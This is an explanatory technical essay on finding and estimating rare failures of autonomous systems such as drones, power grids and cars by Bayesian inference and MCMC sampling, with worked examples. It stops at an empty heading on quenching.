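# Predicting the failures of autonomous systems by Bayesian inference, and repairing designs before deployment

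## Why rare failures are hard to find before deployment

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts in the physical world without a person controlling each step, such as a drone swarm, a driving program or the software that sets a power station's output. Before engineers deploy such a system, they want to know how often it will fail and in what ways. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons why this is difficult. Some parts of the system may be neural networks whose properties nobody understands well. A failure is usually a sequence of events over time, and the number of possible sequences is enormous. The safety requirement also tends to involve other parties. For example, whether a car hits a pedestrian depends on the pedestrian too. By the time serious testing starts, the designers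 have already removed the easy faults, so the ones left are rare.

One response is formal verification, which describes the system as a mathematical model and either proves that no failure exists or finds one. Because it considers every possible course of events, it is hard to apply to large systems, and Corso and colleagues judged that networks with millions of parameters were generally too big for it. The alternative is to treat the system as a black box, feeding it inputs and learning what one can from its outputs.

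### Listing failures by hand

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists a system's functions and components in a table, records how each could fail and what would follow, and rates the risk by likelihood and severity. Hulse and Irshad (2022), in *Synthetic Fault Mode Generation for Resilience Analysis and Failure Mechanism Discovery*, call the analysis helpful but slow, hard to redo as the design changes, and prone to the designers' biases, especially the gaps in their knowledge. Such methods work best for redesigning a machine that already has operating records, since engineers have far less information about a new one.

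Rare failures are also hard to find because faults can combine in so many ways. If a component has m properties that can go wrong and each can take D values, the number of combined states is D^m. Twenty properties with three values each (low, normal, high) give about 3.5 billion. Hulse and Irshad used a program to generate combinations and simulate them in a model of a small rover that follows line markings. The generated faults led to a wider range of hazardous paths than the faults identified by hand, but the simulations took so much computation that they called for more efficient ways to search.

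As a compromise, testers often steer their simulations towards the failures they suspect. Lipkis and Agogino (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, describe this as common practice. It may miss failures that nobody suspected.

### A drone and a gust

In a simple example, a drone has to fly a straight line past a building. The drone and its control software are the *system under test*. The *design*, x, is everything the engineers can choose about the system, such as the planned path or how hard the controller steers back after a push. The *disturbance*, y, is what they cannot choose, which here is the strength of a sideways gust. A *simulator* computes the flight from x and y. The *cost*, J, measures how badly the flight went, and the run counts as a failure if J exceeds a *threshold*, J*.

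Suppose the design is fixed and the gust y follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where a negative value means wind from the other side. Suppose also that the drift equals the gust, so J = y, and that J* = 3. About 99.73% of a bell curve lies within three standard deviations of the mean. The remaining 0.27% splits evenly between the two tails, and only gusts in the positive tail push this drone off course, so its failure probability p is 0.00135, or one flight in about 740.

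The cost J separates passes from failures and also measures how close a passing flight came to failing. A gust of 0.1 and a gust of 2.9 both leave the drone on course, but J shows that the second is a near miss. A search algorithm can use that signal to move towards failures. Corso and colleagues note that a common choice for collision avoidance is the closest distance between the two vehicles. Reversing its sign gives a J.

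The estimated failure rate is only as accurate as the assumption that gusts follow a bell curve. Engineers build such models of disturbances from expert knowledge or data, and errors in them matter most in the tails. If the true standard deviation of the gusts were 1.2 instead of 1, the drone would fail on 0.62% of its flights, 4.6 times the estimated rate.

Real disturbances also take many numbers to describe. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) simulates a car approaching one pedestrian at a crossing, and even there the disturbance has six components at every time step, four for sensor noise and two for the pedestrian's acceleration. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) uses 1,280 numbers to represent the disturbance for a drone formation in uncertain wind.

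### What plain testing costs

Suppose the engineers do not know that p is 0.00135 and want to measure it. The simplest way is Monte Carlo testing: draw a gust at random, simulate the flight, repeat N times, and divide the number of failures by N. Each run behaves like a toss of a very lopsided coin, with variance p(1 − p). The estimate then has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N), and dividing by p gives its relative error:

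relative error = √((1 − p)/(pN))

For a relative error of 10%, this gives N = 100(1 − p)/p, or about 74,000 runs for the drone. Only about 100 of those runs end in failure, and the number of failures determines the precision of the estimate.

*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule in round numbers: if p is about 10^−r, estimating it with a 10% error takes 10^(r+2) runs. Safer systems therefore need more runs to measure. If the drone is strengthened so that only gusts above 4 defeat it, p falls to about 0.00003 and the number of runs needed rises to some 3.2 million. At one minute per simulated flight, run one after another, the original 74,000 runs take 51 days and the 3.2 million take six years. Monteiro and colleagues mention industrial simulations that need up to several days of processor time for a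 single run.

With only 1,000 runs, the engineers would see 1.35 failures on average, and there is a 26% chance that they would see none. In that case they would wrongly estimate the failure probability as zero, and they would have no failure to examine when deciding what to fix.

### What a clean record proves

Zero failures in N runs is still evidence, and a short calculation shows how much. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of N clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^N. Ask which p would make such a record a 5% event:

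(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

After N runs without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure probability is about 3/N. This is the *rule of three*. The limit is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^N = 0.05, which is about 3/N because ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. Any larger failure probability would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The rule is often used in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who read of a complication rate of zero, for samples of more than 30 patients.

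For the drone, 1,000 runs without a failure put an upper bound of 0.003 on the failure probability p. The true value, 0.00135, is within that bound, but a fleet making 10,000 flights would still have 13 or 14 failures on average. To lower the bound to one in a million, the engineers need three million clean runs. The rule also assumes that the test gusts come from the same distribution as the gusts outdoors, and that the design does not change. Any change to the controller produces a new system, so strictly speaking the engineers must start the count again from zero.

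### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Someone who sits down at the simulator may be after any of three things.

*Falsification* is the search for any one failure, meaning a disturbance y for which J(x, y) > J*. In the gust example, 3.1 and 9 both qualify. A stricter version looks for the most likely failure, the failing y with the highest probability under the disturbance model, which in this example is just above 3. Optimisation, path planning and reinforcement learning can all find such failures. They search towards higher cost, so they don't rely on sampling a failure by chance.

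*Failure probability estimation* means estimating p, the chance that J(x, y) exceeds J* when y comes from the disturbance model. Corso and colleagues single it out as important for acceptance and certification. Finding a counterexample doesn't help with this estimate, because a drone that fails once in 740 flights and one that fails once in 74 million both have counterexamples.

The remaining aim is to *sample the range of failures* by collecting many failing disturbances, each kind in proportion to how likely it is. A designer needs this sample to decide which weaknesses to fix. Knowing p is not enough, because a value of 0.00135 could come from one cause or from twenty.

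The literature does not always divide the tasks this way. Corso and colleagues treat finding the most likely failure as a separate task and do not list sampling separately. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) uses "failure probability estimation" for work that also characterises how failures are distributed. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimation also achieves the other tasks it lists, because a method that maps the failing region finds failures in the process and can then identify the most likely one. That is fair for methods that build such a map, and some versions of importance sampling (drawing from a distribution in which failures are common, then reweighting) come close to building one. But a method can also estimate p reasonably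 well with incomplete information about where the failures lie.

### Why one worst case is a poor guide to redesign

The drone, which fails in gusts above 3, might also fail when the wind from the other side is stronger than 3.2, that is, when y is below −3.2. Its failure probability would then be 0.00204, with about a third of that coming from the second weakness. A search for the most likely failure returns a gust of 3. The engineers strengthen the drone on that side until it withstands gusts up to 4, then rerun the failure they found, and the drone passes. The failure probability has dropped to 0.00072, but nearly all of that comes from the second weakness, which the tests have not revealed.

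If engineers search for the most *severe* failure instead, they may spend their effort on a hurricane that the drone will never meet, because the drift in this example grows without limit as the gust gets stronger. To avoid this, the search has to account for how likely each disturbance is.

Finding the worst case can still be useful, because it can rule out failure when engineers can put firm limits on the disturbance. If the highest cost anywhere within those limits is below J*, no disturbance within them makes the system fail. But engineers must be certain that they have found the highest cost, and most practical searches are local. They climb from a starting point to the nearest peak and cannot show whether a higher one exists elsewhere. Delecki and colleagues similarly criticize falsification methods for tending to converge on a single failure, such as the most extreme or the most likely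 one.

Dawson and Fan's experiments show that local search can miss failures that remain after a redesign. One method they tested alternates between a local search for failures and a local improvement of the design. It starts from many points, so it has more than one failure to work with. On a drone-formation problem and a power-grid problem, its own results showed that every failure it had predicted was repaired. But when Dawson and Fan tested the finished designs on 100,000 random disturbances, they found a long tail of failures in both. The same method did predict useful failures on a third problem, in which robots search for hidden targets, so local search does not always go wrong.

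The MIT News article *MIT engineers are on a failure-finding mission* gives a more concrete example from the same work. On simulated power grids, conventional methods identified one transmission line as the most vulnerable. Dawson and Fan's algorithm found that losing that line together with a second one could black out the whole network. An engineer who knew only about the first line would reinforce it and might never look at the pair.

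### The Bayesian vocabulary

Sampling the range of failures means reasoning backwards from a failure to the conditions that could have caused it. Bayesian inference is the standard mathematical method for doing this.

Suppose one drone in 100 leaves the factory with a bent propeller. A drone with a bent propeller drifts on 90% of its flights, and one with a straight propeller drifts on 5%. If a drone drifts on a flight, how likely is it that its propeller is bent?

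The *prior* is the probability before the flight, 0.01 for a bent propeller and 0.99 for a sound one. The *likelihood* is the probability of drift in each case, 0.9 for a bent propeller and 0.05 for a sound one. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for bent and 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 for sound. These are in the right proportion but don't add up to 1, so we divide each by their sum, 0.0585. This sum is the *normalising constant*, which is also the overall probability that a drone drifts. The result is the *posterior*, the probability after the observation, which for a bent propeller is 0.009/0.0585, or about 15%. Bent propellers cause drift 90% of the time, but most drifting drones have sound propellers because bent ones are rare.

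The same method works when the unknown is a disturbance y and the observation is that the system failed. The posterior is then the failure distribution, which describes how likely each disturbance is given that the system failed. The normalising constant, which is a sum of two terms when there are two explanations, becomes an integral over every possible y when the disturbance is continuous, and checking whether a given y causes a failure takes a run of the simulator. Even a coarse grid, with ten values for each of the 1,280 numbers in Dawson and Fan's wind field, has 10^1280 points. Lipkis and Agogino call the constant intractable in all but the simplest cases. In practice, researchers approximate the posterior, usually by drawing samples with algorithms that use only the product of prior and likelihood, without the constant.

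## How the search for failures becomes Bayesian inference

In the propeller example, Bayes' rule gave the likely cause of a drone's observed drift. Engineers usually have no such observation before deployment, so they assume that the system fails and use the same calculation to infer which disturbances to expect in that case.

### The exact failure distribution

The design x stays fixed throughout this section. The prior p(y) is the probability density of each disturbance under the engineers' model of the environment. (The letter p on its own still stands for the failure probability.) Given x and y, the simulator returns the same result every time, so the likelihood of a failure is either 1 or 0. An indicator, written 1[J(x, y) > J*], equals 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes. Bayes' rule then gives

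p(y | failure) = p(y) · 1[J(x, y) > J*] / Z, where Z = ∫ p(y) · 1[J(x, y) > J*] dy

The integral Z is the total prior probability of all disturbances that make the system fail, so it equals the failure probability p. Drawing from the distribution that Z normalizes therefore samples the range of failures, and computing Z estimates p.

For the drone, the formula sets the density of gusts below 3 to zero and multiplies the density of the rest by 1/0.00135, or about 740, which leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The resulting distribution has a mean of 3.28. Half of all failures come from gusts below about 3.2, and only one in a hundred comes from a gust above 4.2, so a typical failure involves a gust only slightly stronger than the minimum needed to cause one.

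Sometimes y does not determine the outcome. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) simulate a car at an intersection where the other vehicle behaves partly at random, so the same sensor errors cause a collision in only some runs. They replace the indicator with the probability of a collision given the sensor errors and leave the rest of the formula unchanged.

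The exact failure distribution is also the ideal sampling distribution for importance sampling, in which the tester draws runs from a distribution q(y) instead of p(y) and gives each failing run the weight p(y)/q(y). If q is the exact failure distribution, every weight equals the failure probability, so a single run would give that probability without error. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which is about language models that almost never fail a benchmark, identifies this distribution as the choice with the least variance. But computing the weight requires the failure probability, which is what the tester is trying to find, so practical methods only approximate the exact failure distribution.

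### Why the indicator gives a sampler no direction

A typical sampler starts at some disturbance and moves in steps, favouring steps towards higher probability. The exact failure distribution has density zero for every gust below 3, so a sampler that starts at 0.1 has no higher density to move towards until it happens to land beyond 3. Samplers that follow the slope of the log density have the same trouble, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and has no slope. Delecki and colleagues point to this problem and to the sudden jump at the boundary between passing and failing runs.

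The usual remedy is to use the cost J to give the sampler the missing direction, by replacing the indicator with a smooth function of how close a run came to failing. Delecki and colleagues measure each run's distance to failure, which is zero for a failing run, and multiply the prior by a normal density with variance ε evaluated at that distance. A smaller ε comes closer to the exact distribution, but a larger one gives the sampler a gentler slope and fills in the gap between separate groups of failures. They found that values between 0.01 and 0.1 worked well.

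The drawback of softening is that some samples are not failures. In the gust example, with distance measured as 3 − y, 25% of samples are failures when ε is 0.1 and 65% when ε is 0.01. In Delecki and colleagues' tests, the share was 98% for a balancing pendulum, 78% for the car at the crossing and 16% for a lunar lander.

### Two softened targets

Dawson and Fan start from a *risk-adjusted cost*, which is the cost plus the logarithm of the prior density. A disturbance scores well if it does a lot of damage, if it is likely, or through some mix of the two. Taking the exponential of this score gives the distribution they sample:

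exponential form: p(y) · exp(J(x, y))

They call it a *pseudo-posterior* because it looks like a posterior, but exp(J) is not the likelihood of anything. One extra unit of cost makes up for a prior density that is lower by a factor of e, about 2.72. The failure threshold J* does not appear in the pseudo-posterior.

It does appear in the version that Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, use for the same purpose a year later:

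threshold form: p(y) · exp(−[J* − J(x, y)]₊)

The quantity J* − J is the amount by which a run falls short of failing. The bracket [·]₊ is an *exponential linear unit*, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and smoothly maps negative ones to values between −1 and 0. Each unit of shortfall therefore divides the weight of a passing run by e. A failing run has a weight between 1 and e, however severe the failure.

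In one proof, Dawson and colleagues replace this unit with a plain hinge, which turns every negative number into zero, so all failing runs have a weight of 1. The hinge is easier to calculate with, and the figures below use it. For the drone with J = y, the smooth unit would raise the share of failures only from 1.7% to about 2.1%.

The threshold form is also safer in one respect, because its weights never exceed e. The weights in the exponential form can grow so fast that no probability distribution exists to sample from. For example, the force of wind on a body grows roughly with the square of the wind speed, so an engineer might reasonably set J = y². Multiplying exp(y²) by a standard normal prior then gives a curve that rises without limit in both directions, and the area under it is infinite.

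### How the scale of the cost decides what the sampler finds

Suppose the engineers measure the drone's drift in different units, so that J = ky and J* = 3k for some positive k. The same gusts cause failures as before, and the exact failure distribution does not change. The exponential form does. The logarithm of the standard normal density is −y²/2 plus a constant, and adding ky gives

−y²/2 + ky = −(y − k)²/2 + k²/2

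The last term does not depend on y, so the result is a normal distribution with mean k and standard deviation 1. Changing the units of the cost has moved the whole distribution. In the threshold form with a plain hinge, changing the units multiplies the exponent by k.

| Target distribution | Share of samples that fail | Mean gust among the failing samples |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 3.28 |
| Exponential form, k = 1 | 2.3% | 3.37 |
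| Exponential form, k = 3 | 50% | 3.80 |
| Exponential form, k = 5 | 97.7% | 5.06 |
| Threshold form, exponent × 1 | 1.7% | 3.28 |
| Threshold form, exponent × 10 | 68% | 3.28 |

With the exponential form, the engineers cannot sample many failures and keep them typical of real ones. At k = 5 nearly every sample fails, but a typical sample is a gust of 5, and the drone would meet a gust at least that strong only about once in 3.5 million flights. Only about one real failure in 4,700 involves such a gust. An engineer who treated these samples as representative would design for extreme gusts and might neglect the less extreme ones that cause nearly all real failures.

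The threshold form does not have this problem. A larger multiplier makes failures more common in the sample without changing the mix of failures, and at a multiplier of 100, failures make up 97% of the sample. But a steep exponent again makes it hard for the sampler to move from ordinary gusts to ones that cause failures, because the gusts in between have almost no probability.

The published costs differ greatly in scale. In Dawson and Fan's search task, robots hide from other robots in an arena of 3.2 by 2 metres, and the cost adds up how far, in metres, each hider stayed outside the seekers' sensing range. If one hider stays half a metre farther away, the weight of that run rises by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.6. In their power-grid task, the cost multiplies every violation of a voltage or power limit by 100, so a violation of 0.05, in the units of the model, raises the weight by a factor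 of e^5, or about 150. The cost therefore steers the sampler towards failure only weakly in the search task but very strongly on the grid. In *RADIUM*, the thresholds range from −0.1 for the search task to 10 for the drone formation, but the multiplier on the exponent is always 1, except in the early rounds, when a procedure called tempering makes it smaller. Whoever writes the cost function sets its scale, perhaps without noticing, because probability theory does not supply the right one.

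The distortion can be corrected after sampling. With the plain hinge, discarding the passing runs is enough, because the failing ones already follow the exact failure distribution. Out of 1,000 samples, that leaves about 17 for the drone, or 685 with the exponent multiplied by 10. With the exponential form, each failing sample also needs a weight of exp(−J). Unequal weights reduce the effective number of samples: by a standard formula, 1,000 weighted samples are equivalent to about 21 equally weighted ones for k = 1, 228 for k = 3 and 41 for k = 5. The *RADIUM* algorithm applies no such correction. That is reasonable if the purpose is to give a repair procedure hard cases to work on, but the samples should not be taken as representative of how the system will usually fail.

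### In what sense this is Bayesian

The exact failure distribution is an ordinary conditional probability, and it is well defined even if no failure has ever happened. If the drone made 740,000 flights, about 1,000 would fail, and the gusts on those failed flights would follow the exact distribution. The engineers learn nothing about the weather by supposing a failure, so tomorrow's gusts still follow p(y).

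The softened targets are harder to interpret. Dawson and colleagues suggest that the threshold form can be read intuitively as a posterior given that a failure occurred. This reading can be made precise by changing the event. If an inspector reports every failed flight and also reports each passing flight with probability exp(−(J* − J)), then the threshold form with a plain hinge is exactly the distribution of gusts on the reported flights. It is a true posterior, but for the event "reported", and with J = y only 1.7% of the reports concern a real failure. The exponential form can be read this way only if the cost has an upper limit, because otherwise exp(J) is unbounded and cannot be rescaled into a probability.

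Dawson and Fan take the word "pseudo-posterior" from Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin (2015), in *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors*. A *Gibbs posterior* is a prior multiplied by exp(−λr), where r is the average error that a predictor makes on a set of observed data and λ is a positive number called the inverse temperature. It is also a Bayesian posterior if exp(−λr) is the likelihood of some model, but Alquier and colleagues do not require that. This appeals to statisticians because they can update a prior without claiming to know how the data arose.

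Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, argue that this is a legitimate way to revise beliefs, not just an approximation to Bayes' rule. Their main requirement is coherence, meaning that two pieces of data should lead to the same beliefs whether they arrive together or one after the other. They show that the exponential formula follows from this requirement. They also require the normalising constant to be finite, a condition that J = y² violates. They leave the analyst to calibrate the weight of the loss against the prior, which is the cost-scale problem that roboticists met later. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) likewise holds that the result keeps its probabilistic meaning only if that weight is calibrated.

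Failure search uses the formula and the sampling methods from this literature, but the guarantees do not carry over. Bissiri and colleagues consider an unknown with a fixed value, such as a population median, which more data would estimate more precisely. The gust has no fixed value to estimate because it differs on every flight. In Alquier and colleagues' work, the error r comes from observed data, whereas J comes from a simulator. Their main theorems bound the error that a predictor will make on new data, and a failure search has no counterpart to that quantity.

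One result does carry over, and it probably gives the best account of the exponential form. Alquier and colleagues derive an identity showing that the Gibbs posterior strikes a balance: among all distributions, it has the lowest sum of average error and a penalty for departing from the prior. The penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the prior, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, divided by λ. Reversing the sign of the error turns the statement round. The distribution p(y)exp(λJ) maximises

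average cost − (1/λ) × KL divergence from the prior

This describes an adversary who chooses the distribution of disturbances to do as much damage as possible, but is penalized for departing from what is plausible. For the drone with J = ky and λ = 1, shifting the average gust to m raises the expected cost by km and incurs a penalty of m²/2. The best choice is m = k, which agrees with the result from completing the square. This interpretation doesn't require assuming that a failure occurred, and the scale of the cost determines how much damage offsets a given amount of implausibility.

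Control theory uses the same device in the opposite direction. The planner supposes success and infers the actions that lead to it, treating exponentiated rewards as if they were likelihoods. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) traces the idea to work on optimal control from 2009 and says that the link between planning and inference is not obvious. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018), one kind of control problem is equivalent to exact inference if the actions fully determine what happens next, and to variational inference, which is approximate, if chance plays a part. When it does, supposing success makes good luck look likely as well as good actions, and a planner who counts on luck plans badly. Failure prediction doesn't have this problem, because the engineers want to infer bad luck. *RADIUM*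 also assumes that y contains all the randomness in the environment.

### The objection about the prior

All of these formulas start from the prior p(y), which engineers seldom know. Dawson and Fan list this as a limitation of their method. In their power grid experiments, they assumed that each transmission line has a 5% chance of being out, independently of the others, though a utility could use the manufacturer's figure. For a robot pushing an object, they assumed that the object's mass is equally likely to be anything from 0.1 to 1 kilogram. Wang and colleagues chose the size of the sensor noise at their intersection "to ensure a reasonable failure rate", but in their hardest scenario they still needed 707 million plain simulations to find 1,028 failures. The resulting rate of 1.45 in a million depends on the chosen noise, so we can infer little from it about how often any real car would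 fail.

How much a wrong prior matters depends on what the engineers want to know. If the true standard deviation is 1.2 instead of 1, the drone's failure probability is 4.6 times higher, as the previous section showed, but the mean of the exact failure distribution rises only from 3.28 to 3.39. The error therefore matters little to someone who only wants to see typical failures. It shifts the centre of the exponential form much further, from 3 to 4.32 when k = 3.

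A different error has the opposite effect. If a light steady wind shifts the average gust from 0 to −0.2, the drone that fails above 3 and below −3.2 still has a total failure probability of 0.00204, but the first weakness's share of failures drops from 66% to 34% and the second's rises from 34% to 66%. An engineer who still assumed an average of 0, and had money to fix only one weakness, would fix the wrong one.

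Errors about dependence can be worse still. This kind of search is supposed to uncover pairs of outages, but Dawson and Fan's grid prior treats outages as independent, so the probability that two given lines are both out is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. If storms bring down the second line in half the cases when the first is out, the true probability is 0.025, ten times higher.

Every other method relies on a similar assumption. A search for the most likely failure also needs p(y), and a worst-case search needs limits on the disturbance, which amount to a prior that treats everything inside them as possible and everything outside as impossible. Writing the assumption down is an advantage because others can dispute it, but it doesn't make the assumption correct.

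Dawson and Fan suggest estimating the prior from historical records, or building it from the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. Records help more with the middle of the distribution than with the tails. If gusts follow a bell curve, measuring a thousand of them would determine the standard deviation to within about 4.5%, which puts the drone's failure probability between 0.0008 and 0.0020. Only one or two of the thousand would exceed 3, which is too few to check that assumption. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, avoid measurement by setting the noise to the maximum that a safety requirement allows.

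For cases where the prior remains uncertain, Dawson and Fan propose *distributionally robust* versions of their algorithm as future work. These would consider every prior within some distance of the engineers' best guess and guard against the worst of them, whereas *RADIUM* uses a single fixed prior. In the gust example, suppose the engineers allow any prior within a KL divergence of 0.02 from the standard normal. Shifting the average gust by 0.2 reaches that limit. For the drone that fails only above 3, such a shift towards stronger gusts raises the failure probability from 0.00135 to 0.0026. The worst prior within the limit raises it to 0.014, by multiplying the density of every gust above 3 by about ten while barely changing the density of ordinary gusts. The engineers get a defensible but pessimistic bound, and they have to choose the figure of 0.02 instead of the prior. Because the worst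 prior raises the density of all failing gusts by the same factor, it leaves the distribution of failures unchanged, so it doesn't show that a different prior might change which of two weaknesses is more likely to cause a failure.

A sensitivity check would catch that without new simulations, because changing the prior does not alter which disturbances cause a failure. The engineers keep the failures they have already sampled and multiply the weight of each by the ratio of its density under the new prior to its density under the old one. Applied to exact failure samples from the two-sided drone, with the average gust moved to −0.2, the check would reveal the reversal. If one weakness is the most probable under every prior that the engineers find believable, they can fix it first with some confidence. However, the check cannot account for failures the sampler never drew because the original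 prior made their disturbances too improbable.

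## Sampling algorithms and what is proved about them

Reweighting only works on failures that a sampler has already drawn, so it matters how samplers move and where they get stuck. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) algorithms take a random walk through the possible disturbances, accepting or rejecting each proposed step. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its probability under the target density π(y), which can be the exact failure distribution or one of the softened forms.

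### Random-walk Metropolis-Hastings

The simplest of these algorithms starts at some disturbance y, draws normal noise η with mean 0 and variance 2h, where h is the step size, and proposes y′ = y + η. A run of the simulator gives the cost at y′, and therefore π(y′). The algorithm then computes

A = π(y′) / π(y)

and moves to y′ with probability min(1, A). Otherwise it stays at y and counts that point again. The unknown normalising constant appears in both densities and cancels.

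With J = 3y, the exponential form for the drone is a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. From y = 0, a proposed move to 0.2 has A = 1.79, so the algorithm always accepts it. A move to −0.2 has A = 0.54, so the algorithm accepts it about 54% of the time. The chain drifts towards 3 because the algorithm rejects more of the moves away from 3.

When many chains already follow the target distribution π, the flow from a to b is proportional to π(a) × min(1, π(b)/π(a)), which is the smaller of π(a) and π(b). The flow from b to a is the same, a property called *detailed balance*, so the chains keep following the target. If the chain can also reach every region, it eventually converges to the target, but this may take too long to be practical.

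Waiting times get longer as the dimension grows. Suppose the target is a standard normal in 1,280 coordinates, the same number as in Dawson and Fan's wind field. With step size h = 0.1, a random-walk proposal from a typical point has about one chance in 10^15 of being accepted, because a random change to so many coordinates almost always makes the disturbance less probable. To get 69% of proposals accepted, h has to shrink to 0.00025.

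### The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm

The *Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm* (MALA) adds a push in the direction in which the log density rises fastest:

y′ = y + h ∇log π(y) + η

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each coordinate of y. Because of the push, moving from a to b is no longer as likely as moving from b to a, so the acceptance ratio needs a correction:

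A = [π(y′) q(y | y′)] / [π(y) q(y′ | y)], where q(b | a) ∝ exp(−‖b − a − h ∇log π(a)‖² / 4h)

Here q(b | a) is the density with which the algorithm proposes b when it stands at a.

Take one step on the same target, the normal distribution centred on 3, from y = 0 with h = 0.1. The slope of the log density is 3 − y, or 3, so the push is 0.3. If the noise comes out at +0.2, the proposal is 0.5. The target density there is e^1.375 times higher, or about 3.96. The proposal landed 0.2 from where the push alone would have put it, so the forward density is proportional to exp(−0.2²/0.4) = e^−0.1. For the return journey, the push from 0.5 would be 0.25, towards 0.75, and getting back to 0 would take noise of −0.75, with a density proportional to exp(−0.75²/0.4) = e^−1.406. Altogether

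A = e^(1.375 − 1.406 + 0.1) = e^0.069 ≈ 1.07

and the algorithm accepts. Without the correction, A would have been 3.96, and the chain would have ended up concentrated too tightly around 3.

The unadjusted Langevin algorithm leaves out the acceptance test. *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes it as essentially gradient descent with added noise. It needs less computation, but its samples come from a slightly wrong distribution. On this target with h = 0.1, their variance is 1.053 instead of 1.

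The gradient term helps in high dimensions. On the 1,280-coordinate normal target, MALA with h = 0.1 has 69% of its proposals accepted, with a step size 400 times that of a random walk with the same acceptance rate. This target is about as easy to sample as any. When the gradient is zero, MALA reduces to the random walk, so comparing the two shows what gradients add. Dawson and colleagues chose the pair for *RADIUM* partly for that reason.

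### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

MALA draws fresh noise at every step, so its path still wanders. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* follows one direction for longer. Neal (2012), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, traces it to a 1987 paper that combined MCMC with the simulation of moving molecules. The algorithm treats y as the position of a particle, gives it a random momentum r from a standard normal distribution, and assigns it an energy

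H(y, r) = −log π(y) + ‖r‖²/2

Improbable positions are high ground, so the particle speeds up as it rolls towards probable ones. The computer follows it with the *leapfrog* method, which repeats three updates with a small time step δ:

1. r ← r + (δ/2) ∇log π(y)
2. y ← y + δr
3. r ← r + (δ/2) ∇log π(y), with the gradient at the new y

After several leapfrog steps, the algorithm accepts the end point with probability min(1, exp(H at the start − H at the end)). Exact motion would conserve energy, so every proposal would be accepted. The test therefore only corrects for the leapfrog method's errors.

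MALA is the special case of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with one leapfrog step and h = δ²/2. In the worked example, the noise of 0.2 corresponds to a momentum of 0.447, and the energy falls from 4.600 to 4.531. The exponential of this decrease is again 1.07.

Longer paths can save a lot of computation. On the target centred on 3, the particle swings back and forth around 3, and after a quarter of a swing its position is 3 plus its starting momentum. Since the momentum was drawn from a standard normal, the end point is a new sample, independent of the starting point. This takes about 16 leapfrog steps with δ = 0.1. MALA with h = 0.1 closes on average a tenth of the remaining distance to 3 per step, so it needs about 44 steps to reduce the starting point's influence by 99%.

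The drawback of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is an extra setting to tune, the time step. *Understanding the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo through its Physics Fundamentals and Examples* (2025) explains that with a small time step, the simulation follows the motion accurately but needs many steps to travel far enough.

### Tempering and sequential Monte Carlo

All three algorithms have trouble with failures that lie far apart. The drone in the earlier example fails in gusts above 3 and below −3.2. If the engineers use the threshold form with the exponent multiplied by 10, the target has a peak at each threshold, and the density in the valley between them is about 300 billion times lower than at the higher peak. A random walk or MALA with small steps would have to pass through that valley to get from one peak to the other.

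Hamiltonian Monte Carlo has a better reputation for moving between peaks. *Bayesian computation* (2015) says it can reach distant regions if it moves for long enough, but *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (2022) lists multiple peaks as a weakness. Both can be right, because the particle's energy also limits how far it can go. To cross this valley from the higher peak, it needs a momentum of at least 7.3 in the right direction, and fewer than one draw in a trillion is that large.

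*Tempering* starts with an easier target and makes it harder in stages. It multiplies the exponent by a number λ that rises from 0 to 1:

p(y) · exp(−λ [J* − J(x, y)]₊)

At λ = 0 the distribution is the prior, which has no valley. For the two-sided drone at λ = 0.1, the bottom of the valley is still 55% as high as the higher peak, so chains cross it easily and can spread over both sides before it deepens.

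How fast λ should rise is a matter of judgement. Dawson and colleagues set it to 1 − e^(−5i/N) in round i of N. With 50 rounds, λ is 0.095 in the first round and 0.39 by the fifth. By then, the valley on the steep drone target would be about 2,000 times lower than the higher peak, so the chains would have only a few rounds to spread out. Dawson and Fan report that tempering wasn't needed for convergence on any of their problems, and say that more work is needed to understand when tempering is necessary.

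Tempered chains can also settle in the wrong proportions. At λ = 0.1, 44% of the probability lies on the negative side, against 34% at λ = 1, and chains that stop crossing too early keep the split from the lower λ. To correct this, *sequential Monte Carlo* weights every sample by the ratio of the new target density to the old one each time λ rises. It then redraws the population in proportion to those weights and runs a few MCMC steps so that duplicates move apart. Bridge sampling and diffusion samplers, which appear in later experiments, also work through intermediate distributions.

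Dawson and Fan say their algorithm is in the style of sequential Monte Carlo, but its pseudocode has no reweighting or resampling. It runs parallel chains on a changing target distribution. When the chains split between two failure modes in the wrong proportions early on, the error can be corrected only if some chains later cross from one mode to the other.

### Quenching

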